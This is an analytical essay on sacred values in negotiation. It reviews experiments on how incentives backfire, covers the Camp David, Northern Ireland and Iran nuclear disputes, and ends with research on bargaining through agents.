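The division between absolutists and everyone else is not entirely neat. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran (2013), in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, recall that incentives to give up the right of return also backfired among people who did not classify it as sacred. These people may have known that their community treated the right as sacred and felt bound by that.

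The researchers also could not assign sacred values at random. They did randomly choose who read about an incentive, so they can show that it made absolutists angrier. But absolutists may differ from other people in ways besides holding the value sacred, and those differences could explain why the two groups reacted differently.

### Iran's nuclear programme

An issue can become sacred quickly, without the long history of disputes over holy land. For *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) recruited 1,997 Iranians online, more than half of them living in Iran. They asked 1,418 about giving up nuclear energy and 579 about giving up nuclear weapons. The programme was sacred to 14% of the energy group and 13% of the weapons group.

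In the plain deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes. In a second version, the United Nations would also pay Iran $40 billion, and in a third, the UN would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. Participants rated how much they would approve of the deal and how angry it would make Iranians.

People who held nuclear energy sacred approved of the deal less and expected more anger when it came with money or a threat. Everyone else responded similarly to every version. Dehghani and colleagues also asked whether the deal seemed designed to mislead Iranians. Adjusting for the answers did not change the results, so suspicion does not seem to explain them.

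This evidence is weaker than that from the 2007 experiments. Reactions to the payment and the threat did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined the two groups. The main results therefore do not show that each would have backfired alone. The fall in approval was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The increase in expected anger passed a stricter test. The participants were also mostly well-educated men, so the sample does not represent Iran's population.

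Neither money nor threats backfired when the deal concerned nuclear weapons. The researchers suggest this is because Iran's government had defended nuclear energy as a sacred national right, while many religious leaders had declared nuclear weapons forbidden. But only 75 people held weapons sacred, and about 25 of them would have read the plain deal, too few to rule out a moderate effect. When the researchers compared the two surveys, the difference in the backfire effect was not quite significant for anger and far from significant for approval.

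Dehghani and colleagues also pointed out that Iran had expanded its nuclear work as sanctions increased, though it might have done so anyway. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief, but the deal let it keep enriching uranium. Material incentives may therefore work on the details of an issue even if they backfire when offered in exchange for giving up the whole of it.

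### Can social pressure change a sacred value?

People who reject money may still be swayed by their own community. Sheikh, Ginges and Atran asked 1,200 Palestinians to rank eight values, including sovereignty over the borders and airspace of a future state, which 84% held sacred. Before ranking them, some participants thought about how strongly other Palestinians supported this sovereignty or how strongly Israelis opposed it. A control group thought about the conflict in general.

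In the control group, participants who did not hold sovereignty sacred ranked it about two places below their other values. The gap was about one place among those reminded of Palestinian support and 0.6 among those reminded of Israeli opposition. Participants who held sovereignty sacred ranked it just under one place below their other values in all three groups. The researchers concluded that sacred values are relatively immune to social influence.

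There are reasons to doubt this. The control group contained only about 40 people who did not hold sovereignty sacred, and they may have ranked it unusually low by chance. Participants who read about a different issue, the right of return, also ranked sovereignty about 0.8 or 0.9 places higher than the control group did, which would be odd if opinions about sovereignty itself had caused the change. Both reminders also gave people reasons to value sovereignty more. Nobody heard that other Palestinians wanted to compromise, so the experiment did not test the kind of pressure a peacemaker would want to apply.

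*Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* reports a more direct test, with about 30 supporters of a group associated with al-Qaeda. When researchers told participants that their peers were less willing than they were to fight and die for particular values, the participants lowered their own ratings of willingness for both sacred and non-sacred values. They were also more outraged by their peers' answers when the value was sacred. People may therefore still hold a value sacred while changing their minds about how far they would go to defend it.

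People with sacred values may also find it easier to hold out. In a second study, Sheikh, Ginges and Atran asked 555 Palestinian adolescents to imagine an Israeli invasion. Of those who held three central issues in the conflict sacred, 75% said they would turn down a pilgrimage to Mecca to stay and resist, compared with 61% of the others. Threatening such a group with what they will suffer without a deal may therefore have less effect. However, the invasion was imaginary, and it would be much harder to turn down an escape from a real one.

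### How well has the backfire effect held up?

Sheikh, Ginges and Atran list replications in disputes over Iran's nuclear programme, Islamic law in Indonesia, and a mosque and Kashmir in India. The University Record's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows* adds Afghanistan. Finding the same pattern in such different places makes the original result less likely to be a fluke. But the same network of researchers, built around Atran, Ginges and Douglas Medin, did this work, so a preregistered replication by an independent team would be stronger evidence than another study from the network.

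The network has continued to defend its conclusions. *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 article, warns that trying to buy off committed extremists could backfire and that business-like negotiations would probably fail, but accepts that people in conflicts may also weigh gains and losses. Brain scans are sometimes cited to support the claim that people treat sacred values as rules instead of weighing gains and losses. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, cautions that the most direct evidence of this kind comes from people selected for their extreme views, so it may not apply to anyone else.

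All the deals in these surveys were hypothetical, so a refugee could express outrage at an offer of a billion dollars a year without giving up any money. Real money might tempt some people who reject it in a survey. It could also make others angrier, because the insult would be real.

### What happens when negotiators bring up their principles?

Unlike surveys of reactions to a finished deal, laboratory negotiations can show whether people reach one. Wade-Benzoni, Hoffman and colleagues (2002), in *Contextualizing ideologically-cased negotiations*, argued, with environmental disputes as examples, that ordinary bargaining theories do not fully explain why ideological disputes so often fail to settle. Some of the difficulty may come from what the parties assume about each other. *Imagined Ideological Differences in Conflict Escalation and Resolution*, a 1993 set of experiments, found that pairs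 took longer to divide hypothetical funds when they believed they disagreed about politics, even if their views were similar. Dutch experiments led by Fieke Harinck found that people identified fewer mutually beneficial trades when they negotiated over values than over personal interests.

*The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009) reports the clearest test of sacred issues. In the study, 212 business students played either a lumber company or a Native American tribe. The company had bought the right to harvest four groves of trees on land the tribe held sacred. The two sides negotiated how many groves the company would harvest, by which method, and how many educational facilities it would provide.

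Before the talks, the researchers asked half the students to write, as passionately as they could, about the principles and convictions that would guide them. The others wrote about how they would approach the negotiation. If the talks failed, the dispute would go to court. Some pairs learned that each side estimated its own chance of winning there at 75%, and other pairs that each side estimated it at 25%.

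| Alternative to a deal | What students wrote about | Impasses | Average joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Principles | 21% | $5.20 million |
| Strong | Approach | 4% | $5.57 million |
| Weak | Principles | 0% | $5.48 million |
| Weak | Approach | 8% | $5.10 million |

To calculate the joint values, the researchers converted the tribe's points into dollars and counted each impasse at the value of going to court. The differences were statistically significant only among pairs with strong alternatives. In those pairs, students who had written about principles also liked their opponents less and found them less credible.

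The impasses account for most of the lost value. With about 25 pairs in each group, the rates of 21% and 4% correspond to about five impasses and one, which is too few to support a general rule. Among pairs that reached a deal, the average value was about $5.5 million after an essay on principles and $5.6 million without one. Focusing on principles therefore made these students less likely to reach a deal, but hardly affected the value of the deals they made.

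### Do people drop sacred claims when they cannot afford them?

Tenbrunsel and colleagues concluded that some issues are "pseudo-sacred", meaning that people refuse to trade them when they have a good alternative to a deal but give way when they don't.

The lack of impasses when alternatives were weak may reflect a wider bargaining zone as well as weaker principles. With strong alternatives, the company expected to gain $1 million in court, so it had no reason to accept a deal that saved every grove, and a tribe that insisted on one was certain to cause an impasse. With weak alternatives, the company expected to lose $1 million in court and would have done better to leave all the trees standing. The tribe could then have reached a deal without giving up any principle. The researchers analysed total scores, which do not show whether a tribe saved its trees or sold them.

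The trees were also sacred mainly in name. On the students' score sheets, the tribe lost 800 points for each grove cut by the harsher method and gained 400 for each educational facility, so two facilities made up for a grove. The deal with the highest joint value had the company harvest all four groves by the gentler method and provide four facilities. Students in a negotiation class could accept this without betraying their own beliefs. Tenbrunsel and colleagues acknowledge that students may feel detached from the issues and that impasses would probably be more common in real disputes.

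Other evidence supports the view that people can compromise on sacred values. Baron and Leshner found that people were more willing to trade a sacred value after thinking of cases where the benefits would outweigh the costs. People also found a genetically engineered wheat more acceptable when the chance of harm was 1 in 100,000 than when it was 1 in 10, although an absolute rule would forbid both.

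The negotiation scholar Leigh Thompson, quoted in Gibson's *Making Sense of the Sacred*, goes further and argues that truly sacred values cannot exist because everyone "has their price". Even if this is true, it may be poor advice for a negotiator. If the seller would give up the oak for $500,000, she might still end the talks over an offer of $2,000.

### Can a negotiator tell a sincere claim from a bluff?

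The term "pseudo-sacred" has two meanings. The Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management* uses it for issues that people treat as off-limits under some conditions but not others, whether or not they realise this. These people are not lying. The term is also used for issues that a negotiator declares sacred purely for leverage, as a seller might if she cared nothing about the oak and wanted a higher price for the house.

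A successful bluff works like one of Schelling's commitments. A buyer can question a seller who says she has another offer, but if she talks about her husband's ashes, further questions seem cruel. She would also be embarrassed to back down.

The 2007 experiments suggest a way to test whether the seller is sincere. If the buyer offers money for the oak, a sincere seller should become angrier and a bluffer more flexible. If he instead offers a plaque in her husband's memory, a sincere seller should soften, while a bluffer gains nothing she wants. Neither Ginges and colleagues nor Tenbrunsel and colleagues tested whether negotiators can use such reactions to detect a bluff. A clever bluffer could pretend to be insulted by the money, although faking anger has its own risks.

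The plaque is the safer offer to try first. If the seller is sincere, it may calm her, whereas an offer of money could ruin the sale. If she is bluffing, the buyer has lost little by offering the plaque. Her past behaviour is also harder to fake than her reaction, so a seller who once paid to reroute a drain around the oak's roots probably does care about the tree.

Bluffing about a sacred value is also harder to back out of than bluffing about price. A seller who says she will not go below $19,000 can still accept $18,000 and call it generosity, but one who says the oak is beyond price cannot take $2,000 for it without admitting that she lied. To gain from the bluff, she has to win a concession on another term, such as a higher price for the house, which the buyer may refuse to pay if he cannot change the garden.

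## When has refusal to compromise on sacred issues paid?

The surveys on sacred values measured anger at imaginary deals, so they cannot show what people gain or lose when their leaders actually refuse to trade. Three long disputes in which both sides declared something non-negotiable provide some evidence.

| Who refused | What they refused to do | What the other side conceded | What the refusal cost |
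|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinian leaders, 2000–2001 | Give up the refugees' right of return or sovereignty over Jerusalem's main holy site | Better terms, but no agreement | No state, followed by years of violence |
| Israel, 2000–2001 | Accept the right of return or give up all claim to the same site | Israeli rule over Jewish neighbourhoods in East Jerusalem, but no agreement | No peace, followed by the same violence |
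| Irish Republican Army (IRA), 1998–2005 | Give up its weapons | The release of prisoners and government posts for its political allies | Repeated suspension of that government |
| Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), 1998–2007 | Share power with the IRA's allies | IRA disarmament and its allies' support for the police | More than four years of rule from London |
| Iran, 2003–2015 | Stop enriching uranium for good | Limited enrichment and relief from sanctions | Years of sanctions |
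| United States, 2003–2013 | Accept any enrichment in Iran | A temporary halt | A much larger Iranian programme |

### Jerusalem and the refugees at Camp David

In July 2000 President Clinton invited the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, and the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, to Camp David for two weeks to negotiate a final peace. One of the hardest issues was a walled hilltop in Jerusalem's Old City. Jews call it the Temple Mount, because their ancient temples stood there. It is also the third-holiest site for Muslims, who call it the Haram al-Sharif. Both leaders claimed sovereignty over it. The Palestinians also insisted on a right of return for the refugees of the 1948 war and their descendants. Israel refused, fearing that the arrival of millions of Palestinians would end its Jewish majority.

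According to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Jerusalem in International Diplomacy* (2001), Barak was the first Israeli prime minister to consider dividing Jerusalem again, in response to an American proposal. By most accounts, the Palestinians could have had about 91% of the West Bank, some land from Israel in exchange for the rest, and parts of East Jerusalem. Arafat rejected the terms, which would also have given the Palestinians custody of the Haram but left Israel with sovereignty over it.

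Arafat's refusal was followed by a better offer. In December, Clinton proposed a Palestinian state on 94–96% of the West Bank. It would have sovereignty over the Haram, and Israel would have sovereignty over the Western Wall below it. Refugees could move to the new state but would have no general right to enter Israel. Both sides accepted with reservations, but American officials thought Arafat's amounted to a rejection.

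The two sides met again at Taba, Egypt, in January 2001. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) describes how the Palestinians formally insisted that Israel accept moral and legal responsibility for displacing the refugees. They played down this demand when Israel offered to accept some responsibility for Palestinian suffering and to let a limited number of refugees return as a symbolic gesture. But Clinton had just left office, and Barak lost an election to Ariel Sharon in February. Arafat told an Israeli newspaper in June 2002 that he would accept Clinton's plan, but by then neither the American nor the Israeli government was offering it.

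By then an uprising had begun that would kill about 1,000 Israelis and more than 3,000 Palestinians by early 2005. Prospect's *Three faces of Jerusalem* traces the violence to the failure to agree on Jerusalem, although Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount set it off. Waiting also weakened the Palestinians' position. The number of Israeli settlers in the West Bank, excluding East Jerusalem, rose from about 200,000 in 2000 to more than 500,000 by 2023.

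### Why did the talks fail?

Clinton and his envoy Dennis Ross mainly blamed Arafat, who in their view turned down every proposal at Camp David without making one of his own. Robert Malley, another member of Clinton's team, disagreed. In a 2001 article, he and Hussein Agha argued that Barak had broken earlier promises, avoided putting his offers in writing and presented them as a last chance. The Palestinians also thought they had already made their main concession by accepting a state on the 22% of the land that Israel had not held before 1967.

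The better terms in December support part of this defence, because they show that the deal Arafat rejected in July was not the best he could get. But they make his later hesitation harder to defend, since Clinton had only weeks left in office.

Brookings' *Peace hasn't got a prayer if conflict turns religious* blames the way both sides argued. Israel had previously asked for changes to the 1967 border because of its security or its settlers, needs that negotiators can meet in several ways, but its case for sovereignty over the Temple Mount was entirely religious. Arafat told Clinton that the Jewish temple had never stood in Jerusalem, which offended even Israelis who would have shared the site.

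Neither leader could easily have sold a compromise at home. Barak had lost his parliamentary majority just before the summit, and Arafat faced Hamas, an Islamist movement that rejected any peace with Israel. These accounts are compatible, so the breakdown does not show how much the sacred claims contributed on their own.

### How Northern Ireland's hardliners came to share power

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 largely ended a thirty-year conflict that had killed about 3,500 people. Under the agreement, unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, would share a government with nationalists, who want a united Ireland. The agreement was vague about when the IRA, which had fought to end British rule, would disarm. It required the parties only to use any influence they had to achieve disarmament within two years.

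The IRA regarded handing over weapons as surrender and announced within weeks that it would not do so. The DUP, led by the Protestant preacher Ian Paisley, opposed the whole agreement and refused to govern alongside Sinn Féin, the IRA's political ally.

David Trimble, who led the more moderate Ulster Unionists, entered government with Sinn Féin in December 1999, before the IRA had given up a single gun. Britain suspended the government ten weeks later because the IRA had still not begun to disarm. The IRA then promised to put its weapons "beyond use", a phrase that avoided suggesting surrender. It destroyed some of them in October 2001, but did so in secret, in front of international inspectors who revealed few details. In October 2002 the government collapsed again over an alleged IRA spy ring, and British ministers took over.

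Voters on both sides moved to the harder parties, as the seats they won in the 108-member Assembly show.

| Party | 1998 | 2003 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulster Unionists (moderate unionist) | 28 | 27 | 18 |
| DUP (hardline unionist) | 20 | 30 | 36 |
| SDLP (moderate nationalist) | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Sinn Féin (hardline nationalist) | 18 | 24 | 28 |

The DUP and Sinn Féin nearly reached a deal in December 2004, but the DUP demanded photographs of the IRA's weapons being destroyed. Paisley had just said that the IRA should wear "sackcloth and ashes", and the IRA refused to provide photographs it considered humiliating. It finished disarming in September 2005 without photographs. A Catholic priest and a Methodist minister witnessed the process and vouched for it, which gave the DUP the disarmament it wanted without a public surrender by the IRA.

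In October 2006 the British and Irish governments published the St Andrews Agreement, and the following May Paisley became First Minister with Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander, as his deputy.

Several terms had changed since 1998. The IRA had disarmed before the government took office, and Sinn Féin had agreed to support the police and the courts. Ministers had less freedom to take important decisions against their colleagues' wishes. The largest parties would nominate the First Minister and deputy First Minister, so DUP members did not have to vote for McGuinness. But the core of the 1998 agreement survived, including compulsory power-sharing and joint bodies with the Irish Republic, and the DUP governed with Sinn Féin after promising its voters for years that it would not. The nomination rule also allowed Sinn Féin's Michelle O'Neill to become First Minister in 2024 without unionist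 votes.

### Did the DUP's refusal cause the better terms?

The DUP's supporters can say that the party obtained what Trimble had failed to get, but the IRA had other reasons to disarm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, its American sympathisers were less willing to tolerate an armed group. In December 2004 thieves stole £26.5 million from a Belfast bank, and police blamed the IRA. The next month, IRA members took part in killing a Catholic man, Robert McCartney, which angered many Sinn Féin voters.

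The DUP also benefited from the risk Trimble took. By sharing power first, he gave Sinn Féin something to lose if the IRA stayed armed. His voters then punished him for the IRA's delays in disarming, and the DUP gained both their votes and the eventual disarmament. If every unionist party had refused in 1998, there might have been no agreement for the DUP to improve.

Unionists also lost fairly little by refusing, because rule from London kept Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom. In 2006 the British and Irish governments warned that they would close the Assembly and work more closely together, giving Dublin a larger role, if the parties failed to agree. That outcome would have been worse for the DUP than a suspended Assembly, and the warning came when the party had already won most of what it wanted.

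The IRA gained from delay as well. Britain had released more than 400 prisoners by the summer of 2000, and Sinn Féin ministers took office while the IRA was still armed. Moving slowly also helped its leaders avoid a large split. The Real IRA, a small group that had already broken away, showed the danger of a split when it bombed the town of Omagh in August 1998 and killed 29 people.

### Iran's claim to a right to enrich uranium

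Enriching uranium raises its share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear reaction. Uranium with low enrichment fuels power stations, while highly enriched uranium can be used in bombs. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy but does not mention enrichment. Iran's leaders argued that the right included enrichment, but the United States wanted Iran to do none.

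Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend uranium enrichment while they negotiated. In March 2005 Iran offered to limit itself at first to 3,000 centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment. The Europeans rejected the offer, and Iran resumed enrichment in 2006 with 164 centrifuges. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000. Meanwhile, the United Nations, the United States and the European Union had imposed increasingly severe sanctions. In 2015 the American treasury secretary, Jack Lew, estimated that Iran's economy was 15–20% smaller than it would have been had it kept growing at its pre-2012 rate.

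In 2013 the United States accepted that a final deal could let Iran enrich some uranium. An interim agreement that November was ambiguous enough that Iran's president could claim it recognised his country's right to enrich, while the American secretary of state denied it. The final deal of July 2015 let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges for ten years. It also capped enrichment far below the level needed for a bomb and limited the stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. In return for these limits, Iran received relief from most nuclear sanctions.

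Iran therefore ended up with more centrifuges than it had asked for in 2005. Critics of the deal, such as the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, thought the United States gave up its demand for zero enrichment just as sanctions were working. Its defenders replied that Iran's programme had grown more than a hundredfold while the United States held out for zero. Both could be right, since the sanctions may have made Iran willing to limit enrichment but not to give it up.

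The gain did not last. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year. When talks resumed in 2025, the United States returned to demanding zero enrichment, and Iran again refused. Israeli and American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment plants that June, eight months before the larger war of 2026. Iran might have avoided some of this by giving up enrichment, but its enemies also objected to its missiles and its support for armed groups abroad.

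It is also uncertain to what extent Iran refused because enrichment was sacred. Dehghani and colleagues asked Iranians about nuclear energy, and only 14% held it sacred. Iran's one nuclear power station ran on Russian fuel, so enriching uranium for electricity was hardly worth the sanctions, but being able to build a bomb quickly may have been worth them. A government that wants to keep that option has a practical reason to call enrichment a matter of national honour.

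### What leaders said about symbolic concessions

The surveys of Palestinians and Israelis suggested that an apology or recognition could calm people whom money made angrier. In *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, Atran, Axelrod and Davis (2007) tested whether leaders would react the same way. In February 2007 they put possible trades to leaders of the main parties to the conflict, and asked 14 people in Syria, the Palestinian territories and Israel to confirm their statements for publication.

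Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return. When the researchers added American money for rebuilding to the proposal, he refused more firmly and said, "we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He said an Israeli apology for 1948 would be important, but only as a beginning, because Palestinians had also lost houses and land.

The researchers asked Netanyahu, then opposition leader, whether he would seriously consider a Palestinian state along the 1967 borders if Hamas and the other main factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. He said yes, provided Palestinians proved their sincerity by changing their textbooks and Israel could adjust the border to protect its main airport from missiles.

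Both men also wanted something material. Atran and colleagues concluded that leaders needed a symbolic concession to open serious talks, but that it could not replace the rest of the deal. Ordinary people with sacred values had sometimes said "perhaps" to a symbolic concession alone. Leaders may be more demanding because they would have to live with the details, or because they were already bargaining when they spoke to the researchers.

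These interviews are weak evidence of what the leaders would have done. A politician loses nothing by calling a hypothetical offer interesting, and the statements he approves for publication are partly meant for his own supporters. Hamas never gave the recognition that Netanyahu described, so his answer was never tested.

Other interviews suggest that a larger payment can deepen the insult. In 2005 Atran's team asked families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. Respondents found 10,000 dinars more acceptable than 100,000, and a million much less acceptable still. A small sum could help a family that had lost a wage or a home, but a fortune would suggest that the bomber had died for money. In *Israel, Palestine, and the Power of Apology*, Atran and Ginges (2009) likewise write that larger payments for peace generally caused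 more disgust in surveys of nearly 4,000 people, but their short article gives no figures for this.

### Ways to reword a sacred claim

Atran and Axelrod think negotiators can often leave a sacred value in place and change what it requires. They base this advice largely on historical examples.

| Approach | Example |
|---|---|
| Drop an outdated claim | Hamas could renounce the antisemitic forgery cited in its 1988 charter, and Israel the slogan that Palestine was a land without people |
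| Use ambiguity | The United States demanded Japan's unconditional surrender in 1945 but let the emperor keep his title |
| Postpone the claim | The founder of Hamas offered Israel a renewable ten-year truce without recognising it |
| Put another value first for now | David Ben-Gurion accepted a Jewish state without Jerusalem in order to have a state at all |
| Concede what matters more to them than to you | The United States sent table tennis players to lose in China in 1971 |
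| Apologise for what you sincerely regret | West Germany acknowledged the suffering of the Jews in 1951 |

In the German case, a refusal on principle clearly got results. Israel was desperately short of money, but it would not discuss payments for the property of murdered Jews until Germany publicly expressed contrition. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer did so in a speech to parliament in September 1951, after long negotiations over the wording. A year later Germany agreed to pay Israel 3 billion marks. Germany could express contrition without giving up much, and it had its own reasons to do so, since Adenauer wanted other countries to accept the new West German state. Even so, many Israelis considered the money tainted, and protesters attacked the Israeli parliament while it debated the talks.

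Rewording can also postpone a quarrel without settling it. The vague promise on weapons helped both sides sign the Good Friday Agreement, but they then argued for years about what they had signed. Many Israelis suspected that a truce without recognition would only give Hamas time to prepare an attack. An apology can do harm if it seems half-hearted. In 2000 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, appeared to apologise to Iran for past offences, but also complained that unelected officials controlled its army and courts. A former Iranian diplomat told the researchers that his leaders took this as a call for a coup.

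### Are some things impossible to divide?

Rewording would not help if a good loses its value as soon as anyone shares it. Hassner argues in *War on Sacred Grounds* that holy places are like this because believers think each one must remain whole, know exactly where its boundaries are, and accept no other place as a substitute. The buyer and seller of a house can settle on a price between their offers, but a worshipper would not value half a temple at half the worth of the whole.

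The political scientist Stacie Goddard, who has studied Jerusalem and Northern Ireland, argues that territory becomes indivisible through the arguments politicians use to justify their claims to it. A leader who appeals to a sacred right may win allies at home, but in doing so he can deny that the other side has any legitimate claim. After he has repeated this argument many times, he can no longer accept a compromise that he might have been able to defend earlier.

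*From Claims to Violence*, a study of ethnic movements, similarly argues that backing down hurts a leader's reputation more when the demands are radical. It adds that governments resist such demands harder when other groups might copy them.

Camp David gives both views some support. The shift from security to religion that Brookings describes fits Goddard's argument. But negotiators tried many ways to divide the hilltop or avoid the question of who owned it, including leaving sovereignty undecided, assigning it to God or entrusting it to an international religious council. Breger (2021) recounts that after the summit Barak consulted the law professor Ruth Lapidoth about alternatives to undivided sovereignty. None of these ideas produced an agreement, which suggests that clever wording by politicians was not enough.

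Hassner thinks such places need not cause wars, because religious leaders can change what a site means to believers. When Israel captured the Old City in 1967, its chief rabbis told Jews not to enter the Temple Mount, for fear of stepping on the site's holiest ground. This made it easier for the government to leave the site under Muslim administration. Hassner and Goddard agree that people can change how they understand a sacred good, but disagree about who can do it and how easily. *What Sustains Wars* takes a middle position, accepting that sacred things may be divisible by nature but arguing that the emotions attached to them make them indivisible in practice.

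### Do religious demands prevent peace agreements?

If religious claims are especially hard to divide, wars over them should end in settlement less often. In 2007 the political scientist Isak Svensson tested this on every pairing of a government and a rebel group in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's list of civil conflicts from 1989 to 2003. Conflicts in which either side had made explicit religious demands were significantly less likely to end in a negotiated settlement. Whether the two sides belonged to different religions made no difference.

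Nilsson and Svensson (2018) report in *What We Know* that 3% of the pairings at war in 1975 were fighting over a religious claim, compared with 55% in 2015. Part of the increase comes from a fall in other kinds of conflict. They also point to agreements with Islamist movements in the Philippines and Tajikistan, and conclude that nobody yet knows whether religious claims as such are impossible to negotiate.

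The lower rate of settlement could have other causes. *Negotiating peace with Islamists* reviewed 57 studies published between 2001 and 2024 and found that researchers attributed the lack of talks to governments as well as rebels. A government that calls its opponents terrorists may refuse to meet them whatever they demand. Groups that never intended to compromise may also be more likely to make religious claims, in which case the claims would reflect their intransigence rather than cause it. According to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Resolving Jihadists Conflicts?*, religion is rarely the main issue in peace negotiations, even in these wars.

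Lindgren and Sonnenschein (2021), in *Bloody, Intense, and Durable*, doubt that researchers can separate religious conflicts from secular ones at all. They ask why a Muslim identity counts as religious and a nationalist one does not, when people may hold the nation just as sacred. Their criticism makes the exact figures less certain, but it does not account for the difference Svensson found, because classifying conflicts carelessly would usually hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

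### Who can wreck an agreement?

A deal that most people accept can still fail if a faction attacks it. In a chapter of the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), Stephen Stedman defines spoilers as leaders who use violence to undermine a peace process. Limited spoilers have fixed aims, such as recognition or security, which mediators may be able to meet. Greedy spoilers ask for more when they see a chance to get it easily. Total spoilers want all the power and will use any concession to continue the fight.

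The right response depends on which kind of spoiler a mediator faces. Concessions may satisfy a limited spoiler, but they encourage a greedy one and strengthen a total one. The IRA's leaders turned out to have limited aims, since they accepted seats in government without a united Ireland. The Real IRA wanted to destroy the Good Friday Agreement, and the governments arrested its members. Hamas's suicide bombings during the peace process of the 1990s helped bring down an Israeli government that favoured compromise. The DUP campaigned and voted against the Good Friday Agreement but did not use violence, so it was not a spoiler in Stedman's sense. This probably helped it, because the governments could offer it better terms without rewarding violence.

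Stedman's categories are easier to apply in hindsight. In 1998 a unionist had good reason to fear that the IRA was greedy and would use its weapons to demand more, and only its later behaviour showed otherwise.

### Which refusals paid?

The refusals that worked left the other side a way to agree. The IRA refused to surrender but was willing to put its weapons beyond use in front of two clergymen. Iran rejected zero enrichment, though it could accept a small amount. At Camp David, both sides claimed final authority over the same hilltop, and nobody found terms that satisfied both.

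The speed at which the refusing side's position worsened also mattered. Unionists could wait in relative comfort, while the Palestinians lived under occupation as settlements grew, and Iran lost oil income every month. Iran still won better terms in 2015 than it had asked for ten years earlier. A painful wait can still bring a gain, but the gain has to be larger to make up for the losses along the way.

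Leaders who will accept a deal also have to be in office when the refusal ends. Tony Blair and Bertie Ahern led Britain and Ireland from the Good Friday Agreement until Paisley took office. Clinton and Barak were gone within weeks of Taba, and Iran's deal barely survived a change of American president. Finally, the hardliners in Northern Ireland had beaten their moderate rivals by the time they compromised, so few voters had a harder party to turn to. Barak and Arafat, by contrast, faced opponents who would call any concession a betrayal.

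These four conditions fit the three cases, but three cases are too few to prove that they matter, since four conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways. Northern Ireland had all four and Camp David lacked most of them, so comparing the two cannot show which ones mattered. The selection is also biased toward disputes that are well known because they ended dramatically.

Whether refusal paid also depends on when the outcome is measured. The DUP's success looks less complete after Northern Ireland's government collapsed twice more, from 2017 to 2020 and from 2022 to 2024. A study that ended in 2015 would have counted Iran's refusal to give up enrichment as a victory.

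## How do people behave when an agent, an arbitrator or an AI handles their claims?

Most Palestinians and unionists had no part in the talks that decided their claims. Their leaders bargained for them, much as people in smaller disputes hand their claims to lawyers, union officials, arbitrators and now AI programs. Someone who hands over a claim can still take a hard line by giving an agent tough instructions or presenting an arbitrator with an inflated demand.

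### Does it pay to send a tough agent?

One of Schelling's ways to make a commitment was to send an agent with no authority to go above a fixed price.

Schotter et al. (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, tested how agents affect the chance of a deal. The researchers suspected that agents explain why real negotiations often break down, while people who bargain face to face in the laboratory waste very little. In their experiment, a client could talk to the agent for two minutes and set a binding price limit before the agent bargained. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) reports that the impasse rate in this experiment was 6% when people bargained for themselves and roughly 15% when a client had one chance to instruct an agent.

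How clients paid their agents hardly mattered. An agent on a fixed fee had no reason to fight for a good price, but clients allowed for this by setting tighter limits, and those limits were the main cause of the impasses. Clients who could consult their agents four times won an even bigger share. If an impasse is worth nothing, a client whose deal rate falls from 94% to 85% needs about 11% more from each deal to break even.

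Agents can also help without any binding limit. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) used the ultimatum game, in which one player makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Proposers kept more when a delegate made the offer for them, whether delegation was optional or required. Responders lost by delegating when proposers could not observe their arrangement with the delegate, because proposers expected the delegate to accept lower offers.

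The proposers may have gained because responders no longer knew whom to blame. Responders may also have been reluctant to punish the delegate. Sally Blount found in 1995 that people accept unfair offers more readily from a third party with no stake in the outcome or from a random device.

In *Lying about Delegation*, Sutan and Vranceanu tested whether a proposer could get the same benefit by pretending to delegate. They recruited 255 students at a French business school and gave each proposer 200 tokens to divide. A proposer could make a poor offer of 30 tokens himself, tell the responder that a delegate had chosen it, and pay the delegate 10 tokens for taking the blame. Responders knew that such claims might be false, but they accepted poor offers more readily when this trick was possible. When delegates could refuse to take the blame, a fifth of them did, and responders were most willing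 to accept poor offers. They may have reasoned that a claim was more likely to be true if a delegate could have refused to support it.

Other experiments found no benefit from sending an agent. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015), proposers had to hire agents who competed for the work, and the agents made significantly more generous offers than proposers did themselves. The researchers think the outcome depends on the agents' contracts and on the responders' power to reject. An agent who wants to be paid may prefer an offer that the responder is likely to accept.

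A tough agent can also provoke the other side's agent. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2000), 72 students played the owners and managers of competing firms. Each owner chose whether to pay the manager for profits alone or add a bonus for sales, which would make the manager compete aggressively by producing more. Everyone could see which contract each owner had chosen. In theory, if only one owner offered the bonus, that owner would earn 450 points and the rival 260, because the rival's manager would cut production to keep prices up. If both offered it, each would earn 290, compared with 400 if neither did.

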